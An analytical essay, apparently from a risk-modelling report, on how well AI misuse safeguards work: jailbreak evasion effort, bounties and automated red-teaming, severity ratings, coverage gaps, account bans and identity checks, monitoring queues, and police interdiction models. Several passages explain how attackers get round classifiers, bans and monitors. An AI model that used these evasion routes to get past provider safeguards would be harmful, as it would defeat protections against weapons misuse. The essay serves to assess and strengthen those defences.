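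This calculation assumes that everyone's hours are equally productive, and that a person's first hour is as productive as their fortieth. The public challenge suggests otherwise. If nobody can succeed in less than 33 hours, 1,000 people working three hours each would all fail, and the invited testers, who averaged about seven hours, may have stopped too soon. Adding people also helps less if they all try the same ideas, and more if they pool partial results.

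Differences in skill make small red teams misleading in another way. In the public challenge, four of the 339 people who passed the first question (about 1.2%) went on to answer all eight. A team of ten drawn at random from the 339 would have had an 11% chance of including any of those four, so about nine in ten such teams would have reported no universal jailbreak. A thousand people with the same mix of skill would include about 12 who could find one. A developer can improve its odds by choosing skilled testers, which is a good reason for Clymer and colleagues' requirement, but it first has to identify them.

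### Bounties and automated searches in 2026

More recent results suggest that even a paid public search leaves a lot undiscovered. Between 20 April and 11 September 2026, Anthropic ran bounties for jailbreaks of its biological weapons classifiers. It then ran an automated red-teaming system on the same eight questions, against three generations of production classifiers. In an October update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company reported that the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier and tied in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

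The comparison uses elapsed times and omits both the price of running the system and the hours the bounty hunters worked, so nobody can yet convert it into an evasion cost for an attacker with $30,000. The ranking of submissions also does not show how close any of them came to an unrestricted model's answers. Anthropic has promised a fuller account. Still, an estimate of E(r) from human testers now looks like an upper limit for anyone with comparable tools, and the tools available to attackers will improve.

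Outside testers also do better than the bounties. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz inferred from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that the UK's AI Security Institute finds new jailbreaks much more successfully than Anthropic's other sources (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). He doubted that the institute was anywhere near the limit of what could be found. If he is right, even tests by the best available red team overestimate the effort needed to get past safeguards, by an unknown amount.

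### Sharing and repair

Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, other attackers only need to find it and learn to use it. Evasion that took thousands of hours then takes everyone else a few hours, for as long as the developer takes to fix the weakness. An attacker who keeps a method private can use it for longer before it is fixed, but every other attacker then has to do the full search.

In its 2025 report, Anthropic estimated that it could often fix a weakness in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, but that a fundamental flaw might need new defences that take weeks to months. The time before the company notices the weakness adds to this delay. In a hypothetical case with four public jailbreaks a year, each unnoticed for 20 days and then repaired in ten, the safeguards can be bypassed for 120 days a year if the periods don't overlap. Cutting the repair time to one day reduces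 this to 84 days, while cutting the unnoticed period to five days reduces it to 60. Anthropic shortens the unnoticed period by paying outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and by running slower, more powerful classifiers over past traffic.

How well fixing a jailbreak limits misuse depends on the kind of help the attacker needs. An attacker who needs daily advice for two months gets only part of it from a jailbreak that lasts 30 days, but one who can collect a complete plan in an afternoon and work from it alone loses nothing when the developer fixes the weakness the next morning. Anthropic thinks non-experts are far more likely to benefit from sustained advice, and has provisionally left short interactions out of its main analysis, though it is uncertain about them. Mowshowitz is less convinced, because an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few specific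 problems, and a single conversation could then matter a great deal.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Jailbreaks differ in what they unlock as well as in how long they take to find, and developers have had no common scale for describing this. In 2026, after redeploying its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic published an early draft of one for cybersecurity, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

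- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has
- breadth, or how many different tasks or targets it works on
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain the method

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise it, for example when no fix is expected, but may not lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

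The scale is useful for risk estimates because it separates the effort of finding a jailbreak from the effort of using it. A jailbreak that took months of specialist work and that a trusted reporter kept confidential scores 0 for discoverability, but it gets the full score once it is public. A rating is therefore valid only for the day an assessor makes it. Ratings can also change as other tools improve. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the rating falls to CJS-0.

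The scale would need changes before it could be used to assess biological weapons risk. Its measure of capability gain gives more weight to help that is useful to experts, whereas the main worry about known biological weapons is help for people without expertise. It also rates a single jailbreak without accounting for how many attackers want one, so it measures severity rather than expected harm.

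### Coverage

Every figure so far assumes that the safeguards are running. The estimate therefore needs a separate term for coverage, the share of traffic, users or orders over which a barrier operates. In the previous section's example, safeguards that added 40 days reduced successes from 0.513 to 0.329 a year. If a fifth of the attackers had a route without safeguards, the figure would be 0.366. This gap in coverage matters more when safeguards are stronger. A delay of 80 days would reduce successes to 0.211 with full coverage, but only to 0.271 with the gap.

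Misuse risk depends on the share of attackers who use a route, which can differ greatly from the route's share of traffic. A route that carries 1% of conversations could carry most of the dangerous ones if attackers learn about it, or none if they don't.

Anthropic leaves some gaps deliberately. It exempts some customers from its classifiers after vetting them by hand, and in February 2026 it still offered one less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, with lighter protections that did not include the classifiers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an accidental gap, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the biological classifiers, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The setting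 that turned off blocking also turned off logging. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had screened these people, but Anthropic judged that many of the vendors could not have stopped even the less capable attackers it worries about.

Anthropic afterwards had one of its models search every message people had sent on the platforms. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

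That is fairly good evidence about the 62 but weaker evidence about the 378. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have obtained a red-teaming role with a vendor, so a red-teaming label doesn't prove that a conversation was innocent. If ten of the 378 transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. The search's reliability also depends on how often the model missed a harmful message.

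A measured evasion cost contains no information about such gaps. Testers measure how long it takes to get past a classifier that is switched on, and neither 50 hours nor 3,000 describes someone who never meets it. Mowshowitz draws a practical conclusion: if he heard that someone had got around Anthropic's classifiers, he would give good odds that the person had avoided them altogether and had not needed a jailbreak. (The model's own refusals may still slow such a person down, so an estimate that assumes no safeguards at all in the gap is on the cautious side.)

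A smaller incident on the same platforms illustrates the importance of detection. A few contractors gained unauthorised access to models including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it from an outside tip, but the access had already been open for several weeks.

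### From jailbreaks to a verbal rating

Anthropic does not turn its measurements into an expected number of deaths. In 2025 it wrote that confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophic harm were not feasible, and it has since rated the risk in words. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

The argument behind the rating goes back to the 2025 safeguards report, and the February report presents it in the same order. A person without expertise needs sustained help, so the most important danger is a highly effective universal jailbreak that is publicly available. The classifiers make such jailbreaks hard to find. Bounties, monitoring and threat intelligence reveal those that do appear, and Anthropic can fix them quickly. The company thinks an attacker is unlikely to succeed by other routes,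 such as developing a private jailbreak or abusing an exemption.

The weakest premise is that Anthropic would know about the jailbreaks that matter. A lack of known public jailbreaks is good evidence only if the search is good, and the automated system's results suggest that the bounties were a mediocre search. The argument also assumes that the classifiers run wherever an attacker might use the model, and this premise failed. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in August that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it now rates the February risk as low instead of very low. No jailbreak had become easier in the meantime. Anthropic added that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems exist, which probably matters more for the rating than the contractors' conversations.

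By Mowshowitz's account, the August report rates the current biological risk as low but not negligible, which he finds reasonable for now. He objects more to the reasoning, especially its focus on universal jailbreaks, and points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. A reader can't tell how many extra hours of effort to get past safeguards would move a rating by one step. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

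METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a different section of the February report, which claimed that catastrophic risk from AI systems automating research was very low. METR had access to some unpublished material, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The review doesn't bear directly on biological weapons, but it is a reason not to treat a verbal rating as settled because the developer has argued for it at length.

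Anthropic gives numbers for a related danger, in which well-resourced groups develop novel weapons worse than COVID-19. As Mowshowitz reports them, the chance that a given group makes an attempt is 1–10%, the chance that the attempt succeeds is 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon is 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group per decade. The overall estimates he quotes run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which would fit about ten such groups. Mowshowitz thinks the chances of an attempt and of use are too low, and he asks whether the chance of success shouldn't depend on how much the AI helps. It should, and the effect of the safeguards should depend on that too, but none of the three ranges comes with a measured evasion time.

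## Detection and account bans by the provider

When an attacker gets past a model's refusals, the provider still has a record of their requests and can close their account. To get another account, the attacker has to spend time and money, and may have to show a document that can be traced to them. A ban ends their use of that provider's AI only if they can't return, and even then they have whatever chance of success they had without it.

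Whether a banned attacker can return usually matters more than how long it takes. The attacker in the earlier example needs 180 requests, so if the provider bans him after every 30 (an invented figure, like the others here), he has to come back five times. If a new account takes two days, the bans add ten days, which cuts successes by about a tenth when attackers are willing to spend 90 days on average. If instead one return in five fails for good, because the attacker can't pass an identity check or loses his nerve, only a third of attackers get through all five returns.

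A case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026, gives an idea of the real cost. In May 2026 the company's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced it to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service, and the company banned every account it could connect to the platform. The operator had access again within days. The platform's developers also arranged for a competitor's model to take the requests that Claude would refuse. (Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biological cases meant any harm.)

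### The ban evaluation

Clymer and colleagues use a separate ban evaluation to set the time penalty that testers in the main red-team test receive in place of a ban. In this evaluation, a second red team tries to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Hired testers can't break the law, so experts then adjust the result to account for illegal methods. If the second team needs two days per account and the experts reduce that to one, five bans add five days to a tester's evasion time.

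The paper suggests that a developer needs to do this only once for each set of identity checks, and might find the figure in existing studies. That seems optimistic, because the speed and price of a new account depend on who is selling, and Anthropic describes a criminal market in access to AI models. The experts' adjustment may also matter more than the measurement, since the largest account networks that Anthropic finds typically rely on fraud, which the second red team can't commit.

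An attacker with savings can buy new accounts, just as he can buy jailbreaks. At a hypothetical $200 per ready-made account, five replacements would cost $1,000, or about 3% of the novice's $30,000. Buying them would take him hardly any time.

The evaluation also has to match the timing of bans in the deployed system. If that system bans users only after human review, a tester who incurs the penalty immediately does so weeks before an attacker would. The hypothetical provider in Clymer and colleagues' paper apparently avoids this problem, because the paper mentions human review only for cases serious enough to report to the authorities. If the provider does ban users without review, it has to accept that some of them will be innocent.

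### How many accounts one operator can run

The best evidence on surviving account bans comes from companies that wanted Claude's answers as training data. Training one model on another's answers, called distillation, is a standard technique, but Anthropic treats covert, large-scale distillation of its models as abuse and reports campaigns by seven Chinese AI developers since February 2026. The attributions and counts are Anthropic's own, and these developers are its competitors. The last column below is calculated by division.

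| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Traffic | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million exchanges on the peak day | About 860 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days | About 6 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 exchanges in ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 requests in 20 days | About 13 |

Alibaba had two pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which held nearly 5,000, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from the campaign between May and July. A ban barely delays such an operator because it already has replacement accounts. Adding up the rows would count some accounts twice, since some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from Xiaomi.

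Individuals, as well as large companies, can run many accounts. For example, one person in a rural district of Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

Distillation is a poor guide to how easily a provider can detect other misuse, because it needs enormous volumes of traffic, which gives the provider a lot to notice. A novice who makes three requests a day needs only one account and stands out much less, although he probably has no spare if the provider bans it.

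Anthropic tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation and ban them together, and it can require proof of identity from users who show signs of abuse. It gives no figures for how many people fail that check or how many of them later return. An analyst would need both figures to estimate the effect of its bans.

Stronger safeguards can also push an attacker to other models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first targeted the cyber skills of Claude Fable, gave up when the safeguards degraded its results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker. An estimate for Fable alone would count this as a success, but the total risk fell only if the substitutes were less useful.

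### Ninety attackers among ten thousand flags

To ban attackers, a provider must first find them among its ordinary users. Suppose a hypothetical provider has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers, and its monitoring flags 90% of attackers (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of everyone else. Even a monitor this good would flag about 10,000 innocent users along with 90 attackers, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would belong to an attacker.

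Reviewers then have to check 10,090 flagged accounts. At half an hour each, this takes about 5,000 hours, or 88 days for ten full-time reviewers. If they check the accounts in random order and an attacker needs another 30 days of help after the system flags him, the probability that they reach him in time is 30/88, or 0.34. Since the system flags him with probability 0.9, the chance of stopping him is 0.9 × 0.34 = 0.31, even if the reviewers never make a mistake and he never comes back.

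In this situation, raising the monitor's sensitivity from 90% to 99% increases the chance of a stop only from 0.31 to 0.34. Doubling the number of reviewers or halving the false alarms increases it to about 0.61. A risk estimate that treats a classifier's sensitivity as the chance of detection and ignores the queue will therefore be badly wrong.

The provider could skip the review and ban everyone it flags, but this would ban 10,000 innocent people along with 90 attackers. A milder response is to demand proof of identity. If 98% of the innocent users comply, 200 lose access, and each attacker must leave, reveal his identity or find a false one.

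A second automatic check would probably repeat some of the first one's mistakes and so shorten the queue less than an independent one would, because the innocent people whom a monitor flags tend to be those whose work resembles an attack. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that when the firm tested Claude Fable, the cyber safeguards reacted to the routine work of legitimate security professionals.

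Sometimes even a careful reader could not tell from the traffic whether an account is malicious. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to find suppliers for military customers, and Anthropic notes that each of his requests looked mundane on its own. In two of Anthropic's biological cases, the classifier did almost nothing to stop researchers working on venoms and toxins. Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons, whereas this was new research that could lead to medicines or poisons. A sensitivity of 90% is meaningful only once someone has decided which accounts count as malicious.

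### Bans before and after the useful answer

A ban can only withhold help that the attacker doesn't have yet. If he needs the AI system for 60 days and permanently loses access on day 20, he gets only a third of the help. If he loses access on day 61, his chance of success in this attempt is unchanged. The ban may still prevent his next attempt, so its effect belongs in the model's estimate of the number of attempts, not in its estimate of the chance that one succeeds.

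Several of Anthropic's bans came late in this sense. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local machines with a different model, and Anthropic acknowledges that banning the consultant didn't affect it. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and test-fired one, apparently without success. By the time of the ban, the group had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

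Anthropic says it calls a weapons operation "disrupted" when it has banned every account it could link to the actor, "which shut down the whole operation". The claim of a complete shutdown looks too strong for the Yemeni group. An analyst who counts every disrupted operation as an interdiction will overestimate how often bans stop an attempt.

The problem is worse for cybercrime because attacks can be fast. In one of the report's cases, criminals stole an enterprise software company's data in bulk within hours of first gaining access, while the review queue in the worked example would take 44 days on average to reach them. The report also describes a user who had Claude draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox, in about an hour.

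Influence operations give the provider more time to act, because the articles and fake personas pass through its systems before the public sees them. Anthropic banned a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites and had published at least 8,913 articles, and says it acted before the network found a real audience. The ban's effect is hard to assess because the network might have failed anyway. Most of the influence content that Anthropic uncovered drew little or no genuine engagement.

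### Can monitoring make up for weak refusals?

AI safety researchers have discussed since 2024 whether a provider can contain catastrophic misuse even if people can still jailbreak its models. The argument for containment relies on identity checks, monitoring and bans, and assumes that a small group of non-experts would need hundreds or thousands of answers to build a biological weapon. The provider would keep dangerous biology out of its ordinary model and offer it through a separate, more expensive service, open only to users who had proved their identity, for instance with a passport. Several different monitors would check the requests and answers, and specialists would read the most suspicious ones. The provider would permanently ban users caught this way and refer them to the police.

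The monitors can be useful even if they miss most harmful requests, because they need to catch an attacker only once, whereas an ordinary classifier has to block nearly every harmful request to be worth much. If the specialists have time to read one request in a thousand, and at this rate the system catches 5% of a skilled attacker's harmful requests, his chance of never being caught over 100 such requests is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

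Putting biology in a separate service also reduces the base-rate problem. If 50,000 people use the service and all 100 attackers are among them, the monitor from the previous example flags 90 attackers and only about 50 innocent users. Ten reviewers could check all of these accounts in a day.

The 0.6% figure depends on the assumption that every request carries the same independent risk, which is probably the weakest step in the argument. An attacker who finds a way past all the monitors will use it every time. Suppose one attacker in ten has such a method and faces a 0.1% risk of being caught on each request, while the rest face a 5.5% risk. The average is still about 5%, but now 9% of attackers make all 100 requests without being caught, almost all of them from the group with the method. Mixing different monitors makes such a method harder to find. The argument's proponents would test this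 with red teams of biologists and AI specialists, who should face a very high risk of being caught within about 50 varied requests.

The number of requests an attacker needs matters just as much. If five good answers are enough, 77% of attackers escape. Critics expect a few requests to be enough once AI systems are better than human experts at biological design. One reply is that the world may have changed beyond recognition by then, though that offers little reassurance. Specialised design tools could reach that level earlier, but they have so few legitimate users that a provider might have a human screen every request.

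The argument also depends on bans lasting and reviewers working quickly. Checking every user's passport is a much stronger measure than checking only on suspicion, as Anthropic describes, and the threat of prosecution does little to deter a group working for its own government. If an attacker can make his 100 requests in a week and the reviewers are two weeks behind, they catch him after he has finished.

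Even if each attacker had only a 0.6% chance of getting through, about one in a group of 200 would be expected to succeed. To address this, a proposed tripwire would require the provider to improve its monitoring substantially or close the service if more than three police investigations into weapons attempts were open at once. The tripwire helps only if the provider catches the early attackers.

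Competition also gives every provider a reason to check less than it should. A student who works on vaccines might trigger the monitors, lose access and move to a provider that checks less.

Cybercrime is different because the harm comes from volume. Many people already hack for a living, and an AI system adds to the damage mainly by making their work cheaper. It might take 100,000 harmful requests to cause $100 million of damage, so the provider can tolerate missing many more of them. But the provider can't remove hacking skills from its main model without ruining it for programmers, and it may be unable to check every user's identity.

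Anthropic's experience supports part of the argument. After its five biological cases, the company concluded that it can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users, because a classifier can't reliably determine intent from technical work. Overall, the argument is fairly convincing for a lone novice who needs sustained help and has one identity, but weak for an organisation with 5,000 accounts.

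### Counting the people who were caught

Providers' own records are the main evidence of how people misuse AI systems in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) calls Anthropic's September report the company's most detailed account so far. Anthropic warns that the cases aren't typical, because it picked the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI publishes similar reports about its own users. Such reports can show that a type of misuse happens and give a minimum number of attempts, but they can't give a detection rate because nobody knows how many people the companies missed.

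A larger and more systematic dataset has the same gap. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100, which adds points for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact.

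Guru and colleagues add the scores for each factor instead of multiplying them, because a product is zero when any factor is zero. Multiplying would assign no risk to an inexperienced user who accidentally builds a working exploit without malicious intent, although defenders would want to know about him. Adding suits a tool for deciding whom to investigate first, but it means that the scores can't be used in a risk model that multiplies probabilities. An account with 80 points isn't twice as dangerous as one with 40, and the researchers state that a score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

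The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think more actors are using AI for work inside compromised networks, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Better detection could in principle explain the whole change. For example, the attackers might have stayed the same, with equal numbers of low-risk and higher-risk actors in both periods. If Anthropic caught 40% of the low-risk actors in each period, and its catch rate for higher-risk actors rose from 20% to 51%, the higher-risk share of caught accounts would still rise from 33% to 56%.

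Selection happens at a second stage too. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the same study, explains that the 832 accounts are only the banned ones with enough detail to assess thoroughly. This probably overrepresents heavy users relative to people the company banned early. The summary also shows that an attacker's skill is hard to judge from account activity, because the least skilled actors used about 16 attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

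### Estimating how many were missed

Planted test accounts would give the most direct estimate of sensitivity. The provider, or preferably an outside auditor, opens accounts that behave like attackers without telling the monitoring team, and counts how many the team finds. If it finds 45 of 50, the best estimate of sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 97%. The result applies only to the kinds of behaviour the accounts imitated. Anthropic describes no such test in either study. Clymer and colleagues' main evaluation is similar, because the developer records each time the system would have banned a tester, but those testers know they are in a test.

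Anthropic has rescanned old traffic with better tools or more attention. It searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. The company doesn't report how many of the concerning efforts its normal monitoring had overlooked, which would help estimate the missed share. A rescan can also only cover data that is still stored. Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic requires queries to Fable to be retained for 30 days, a shorter period than most of the preparation times in the earlier sections.

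Outside tips have also exposed cases that Anthropic's monitoring had apparently missed, including two of the nine influence operations in the September report. The investigators INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI led it to one in Kenya with a tip about people who had returned to OpenAI's platform after earlier enforcement.

Tips from outsiders could be used to estimate how many operations go undetected if providers published a little more. Suppose a provider's own monitoring finds 70 operations and outsiders independently find 20. If the provider also found 14 of the outsiders' 20, its catch rate is about 70%, which implies about 100 operations in total. The provider and the outsiders found 76 between them, so about 24 remain undetected. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. For this estimate, a provider would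 have to report tips about operations it already knew of, but Anthropic's cases include only tips that gave it new information.

The estimate would still be too favourable, because conspicuous operations are more likely to end up on both lists. The method also works only for misuse that outsiders can see. Journalists can find a network of fake news sites but not someone quietly learning to grow a pathogen, and planted accounts are probably the only practical test for that kind of attempt.

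## Interdiction by police and intelligence services

A user whom an AI company has banned can carry on with his plan, and he still has to finish it before the police find him. Risk models can treat this as a race. Suppose a plot finishes at a constant rate μ if nobody interferes, and the police find it at a constant rate δ. In any short interval the chance that the race ends is proportional to δ + μ, and δ is the police's share of that, so

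chance of interdiction = δ / (δ + μ)

If a plot takes a year on average to complete (μ = 1 per year) and the police detect each plot at a rate of δ = 1.5 per year, they will detect 60% of plots before completion. The odds of detection are δ to μ, here 3 to 2. These equal the odds of interdiction only if the police always act in time.

The first section gave plotters a 0.41 chance of staying uncaught at a detection rate of 0.1 per month, assuming that preparation takes exactly nine months. If preparation times instead average nine months and vary as in the race formula, the chance rises to 0.53, because many plots finish quickly and leave the police little time to detect them.

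### Plots as customers, agents as servers

The rate δ depends on how many people are looking for plots and how many of them are already busy. In *Terror Queues*, Kaplan (2010) modelled this with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, treating new plots as arriving customers and undercover agents as the staff who serve them. Because plots are hidden, an agent has to find one before service can begin. A plot that ends in an attack corresponds to a customer who leaves without being served.

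New plots arrive at a rate of α per year, and a plot that nobody has found finishes at rate μ. There are f agents, each of whom may be a team of officers and informants. Every free agent finds any given hidden plot at a rate d. (Kaplan writes δ for this rate, but here δ is the rate for all free agents together.) An agent who finds a plot stays with it until the arrests, which takes 1/ρ years on average, and can't look for other plots in the meantime. With X hidden plots and Y detected ones, Y agents are busy, so δ = d × (f − Y). When the numbers are steady,

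α = μX + ρY

d × X × (f − Y) = ρY

The first equation holds because every plot ends in an attack or an interdiction. The second sets the number of plots that agents find each year equal to the number they finish dealing with.

Real staffing figures are secret, so Kaplan's example is hypothetical. There are 100 new plots a year and 30 agents, a plot takes a year to finish, interdiction takes three months after detection, and d = 0.1 per year. With these values, the model gives 40 hidden plots and 15 busy agents. The 15 free agents together give δ = 1.5, and the police stop 60% of plots. If following a plot took no time, all 30 agents would be searching and the police would stop 75%.

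The first row below is Kaplan's example, and the others come from solving his equations with different inputs.

| Case | Busy agents | Share of plots interdicted | Attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 plots a year, 30 agents | 15 | 60% | 40 |
| Twice as many plots | 22 | 44% | 112 |
| Plots finish twice as fast | 12 | 48% | 52 |
| Twice as many plots, twice as fast | 18 | 37% | 126 |
| Twice as many agents | 20 | 80% | 20 |

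Doubling the number of plots nearly triples the number of attacks, from 40 to 112, because it leaves only eight agents free to search instead of 15. Thirty agents who each need three months per plot can stop at most 120 plots a year. If an AI system draws in more attackers, each one also becomes more likely to get past the police. An estimate that multiplies attempts by a fixed chance of success leaves this out, and would put the number of attacks at 80 instead of 112.

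False leads also occupy agents. Kaplan illustrates this with suicide bombings in Israel from 2000 to 2007, when there were 19 successful bombings a year and, according to unpublished data from the security agency, about 66 interdicted ones, an interdiction rate of 78%. He assumes 50 teams, three months to prepare a bombing, and nine false leads for every real plot that the teams investigate. Under those assumptions, about four teams are following real plots, 37 are following false leads and fewer than nine are free. Without the false leads, the same equations give an interdiction rate of about 95%.

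The nine-to-one ratio is Kaplan's guess, but false leads certainly outnumber real ones in practice. In his lecture slides, Kaplan quotes a US Justice Department audit which found that the FBI recorded about 108,000 potential terrorist threats between July 2004 and November 2007, and that the overwhelming majority had no link to terrorism. Investigators have to handle referrals from AI providers along with their other leads, so if most referrals concern innocent users, they could lower the chance of catching anyone else.

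*Differential Terror Queue Games*, by Wrzaczek, Kaplan and colleagues (2017), models attackers who benefit when many agents are busy with known plots, because those agents can't detect new ones.

### Estimating the plots that nobody has found

Kaplan's model can also be used to estimate the number of hidden plots, X, for example from the number of attacks that happen. Hidden plots turn into attacks at rate μ, so X equals attacks per year times the average time to finish a plot. For Israel, 19 attacks a year times a quarter of a year gives 4.75 hidden plots. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the quarter of a year, which Kaplan assumed.

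The other way to estimate the number of hidden plots uses the number of busy agents, which an agency can observe. In the hypothetical example, the best estimate is 40 hidden plots when 15 agents are busy, and it rises by about one for every two additional busy agents. But the correlation between busy agents and hidden plots is only 0.21, so knowing how many agents are busy reduces the variance in the number of hidden plots by about 4%. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed rates.

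Kaplan tested what happens when the number of new plots changes without the agency knowing. In 1,000 simulations, the agency estimated the rate of new plots from one year's attacks and detections, then used that rate to estimate how many plots were hidden. The method underestimates hidden plots during a surge. After a jump from 100 to 150 new plots a year, its average estimate was 56 when the true average was 65, an error of about 14%.

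### How long plots last

For evidence on μ in the race formula, Kaplan (2012) used court records in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*. He started from a New York University database of 1,054 terrorism prosecutions between September 2001 and June 2011. Most defendants had no link to a specific plot against the United States. He found 26 jihadist cases with plans to attack Americans and added nine from another study. Of these 35 plots, 28 ended in arrests and seven in an attack or an attempted one. The widely used figure of 80% interdicted comes from these counts.

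Nobody knows exactly when a plot begins, so Kaplan looked for the earliest and latest dates each one could have started. For the plot against the Fort Dix army base, these were January 2006, when the men trained with firearms, and August 2006, when they scouted the base. They were arrested in May 2007, so the plot lasted between 9 and 16 months. He could date 30 of the 35 plots this way. He then fitted a distribution to the durations, treating every start date between the two limits as equally likely and correcting for plots that a study with fixed start and end dates would miss.

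The plots lasted 270 days on average, with a standard error of about 40, and 95% lasted between 33 and 750 days. The best simple fit was a distribution with two phases, such as choosing a target and then arranging the attack. It fitted significantly better than a single constant rate, so the simplest race formula doesn't quite match the data. About three such plots were in progress in the United States at any time (35 plots over 9.8 years, multiplied by 270 days).

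The 270-day average runs until the arrest or the attack, whichever came first, so with constant rates, 1/270 per day is the total rate at which plots end, μ + δ. If the police stop 80% of plots, δ is four times μ and the total rate is 5μ. An undisturbed plot would then take 1,350 days on average, or nearly four years. An analyst who used 270 days instead would make attackers look five times as fast as the model implies.

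The measured duration of a plot also includes time after the police have found it. IIASA, an international research institute, gives the example of Quazi Nafis, who tried to blow up the New York Federal Reserve Bank in 2012. Undercover FBI agents had deceived him for months and supplied the fake bomb. The length of such a plot depends partly on when the FBI chooses to make an arrest.

### Doubling the agents and halving the plot

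IIASA's account of a 2013 talk by Kaplan gives a much-simplified result from his model, in which doubling the number of FBI agents would increase detection from 80% to 89%. This increase is calculated from the model and has not been tested in practice.

Kaplan assumes that the chance per day of detecting a plot is always the same multiple, k, of the chance per day that the attack takes place. His reason, given in a blog post for Oxford University Press, is that attackers become more active as the attack approaches and so give agents more chances to notice them. The share of plots interdicted is then k/(k + 1), even if both rates change during the plot. At an interdiction rate of 80%, k is 4. If doubling the number of agents doubles the detection rate, k rises to 8 and the interdiction rate to 8/9, or 89%. Attacks fall from 20 to 11 in every 100 plots, and another doubling would bring them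 to six.

The starting rate of 28 out of 35 comes from a small sample. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 90%, so the rate after doubling the agents could be from 78% to 95%. The calculation also leaves out congestion. In the queue example, doubling the agents raises the odds from 1.5 to 4, more than the factor of two this rule predicts, because a smaller share of the agents is busy.

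Attackers' use of AI could also change the odds of interdiction. Suppose an AI system halves the length of a plot and the police find plots at the same rate per day as before. The odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, so the police stop 67% of plots instead of 80%. Attacks rise from 20 to 33 in every 100 plots, an increase of two thirds, even though the AI system hasn't made any single step more likely to work. An estimate that keeps interdiction at its historical level would leave out this increase.

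The result depends on whether the risk of detection grows with each day of a plot or with each action the attacker takes. Under Kaplan's assumption, whatever doubles the chance of an attack on a given day also doubles the chance of detection, so the police would still stop 80% of the faster plots. That seems right if the attacker takes all the same actions in half the time. If the AI system replaces the actions that used to expose him, such as asking an expert for help or recruiting an accomplice, the odds of stopping him could fall even below 2 to 1. Kaplan reports that the American data are consistent with his assumption, but with only seven attacks in the sample, they would be consistent with many others.

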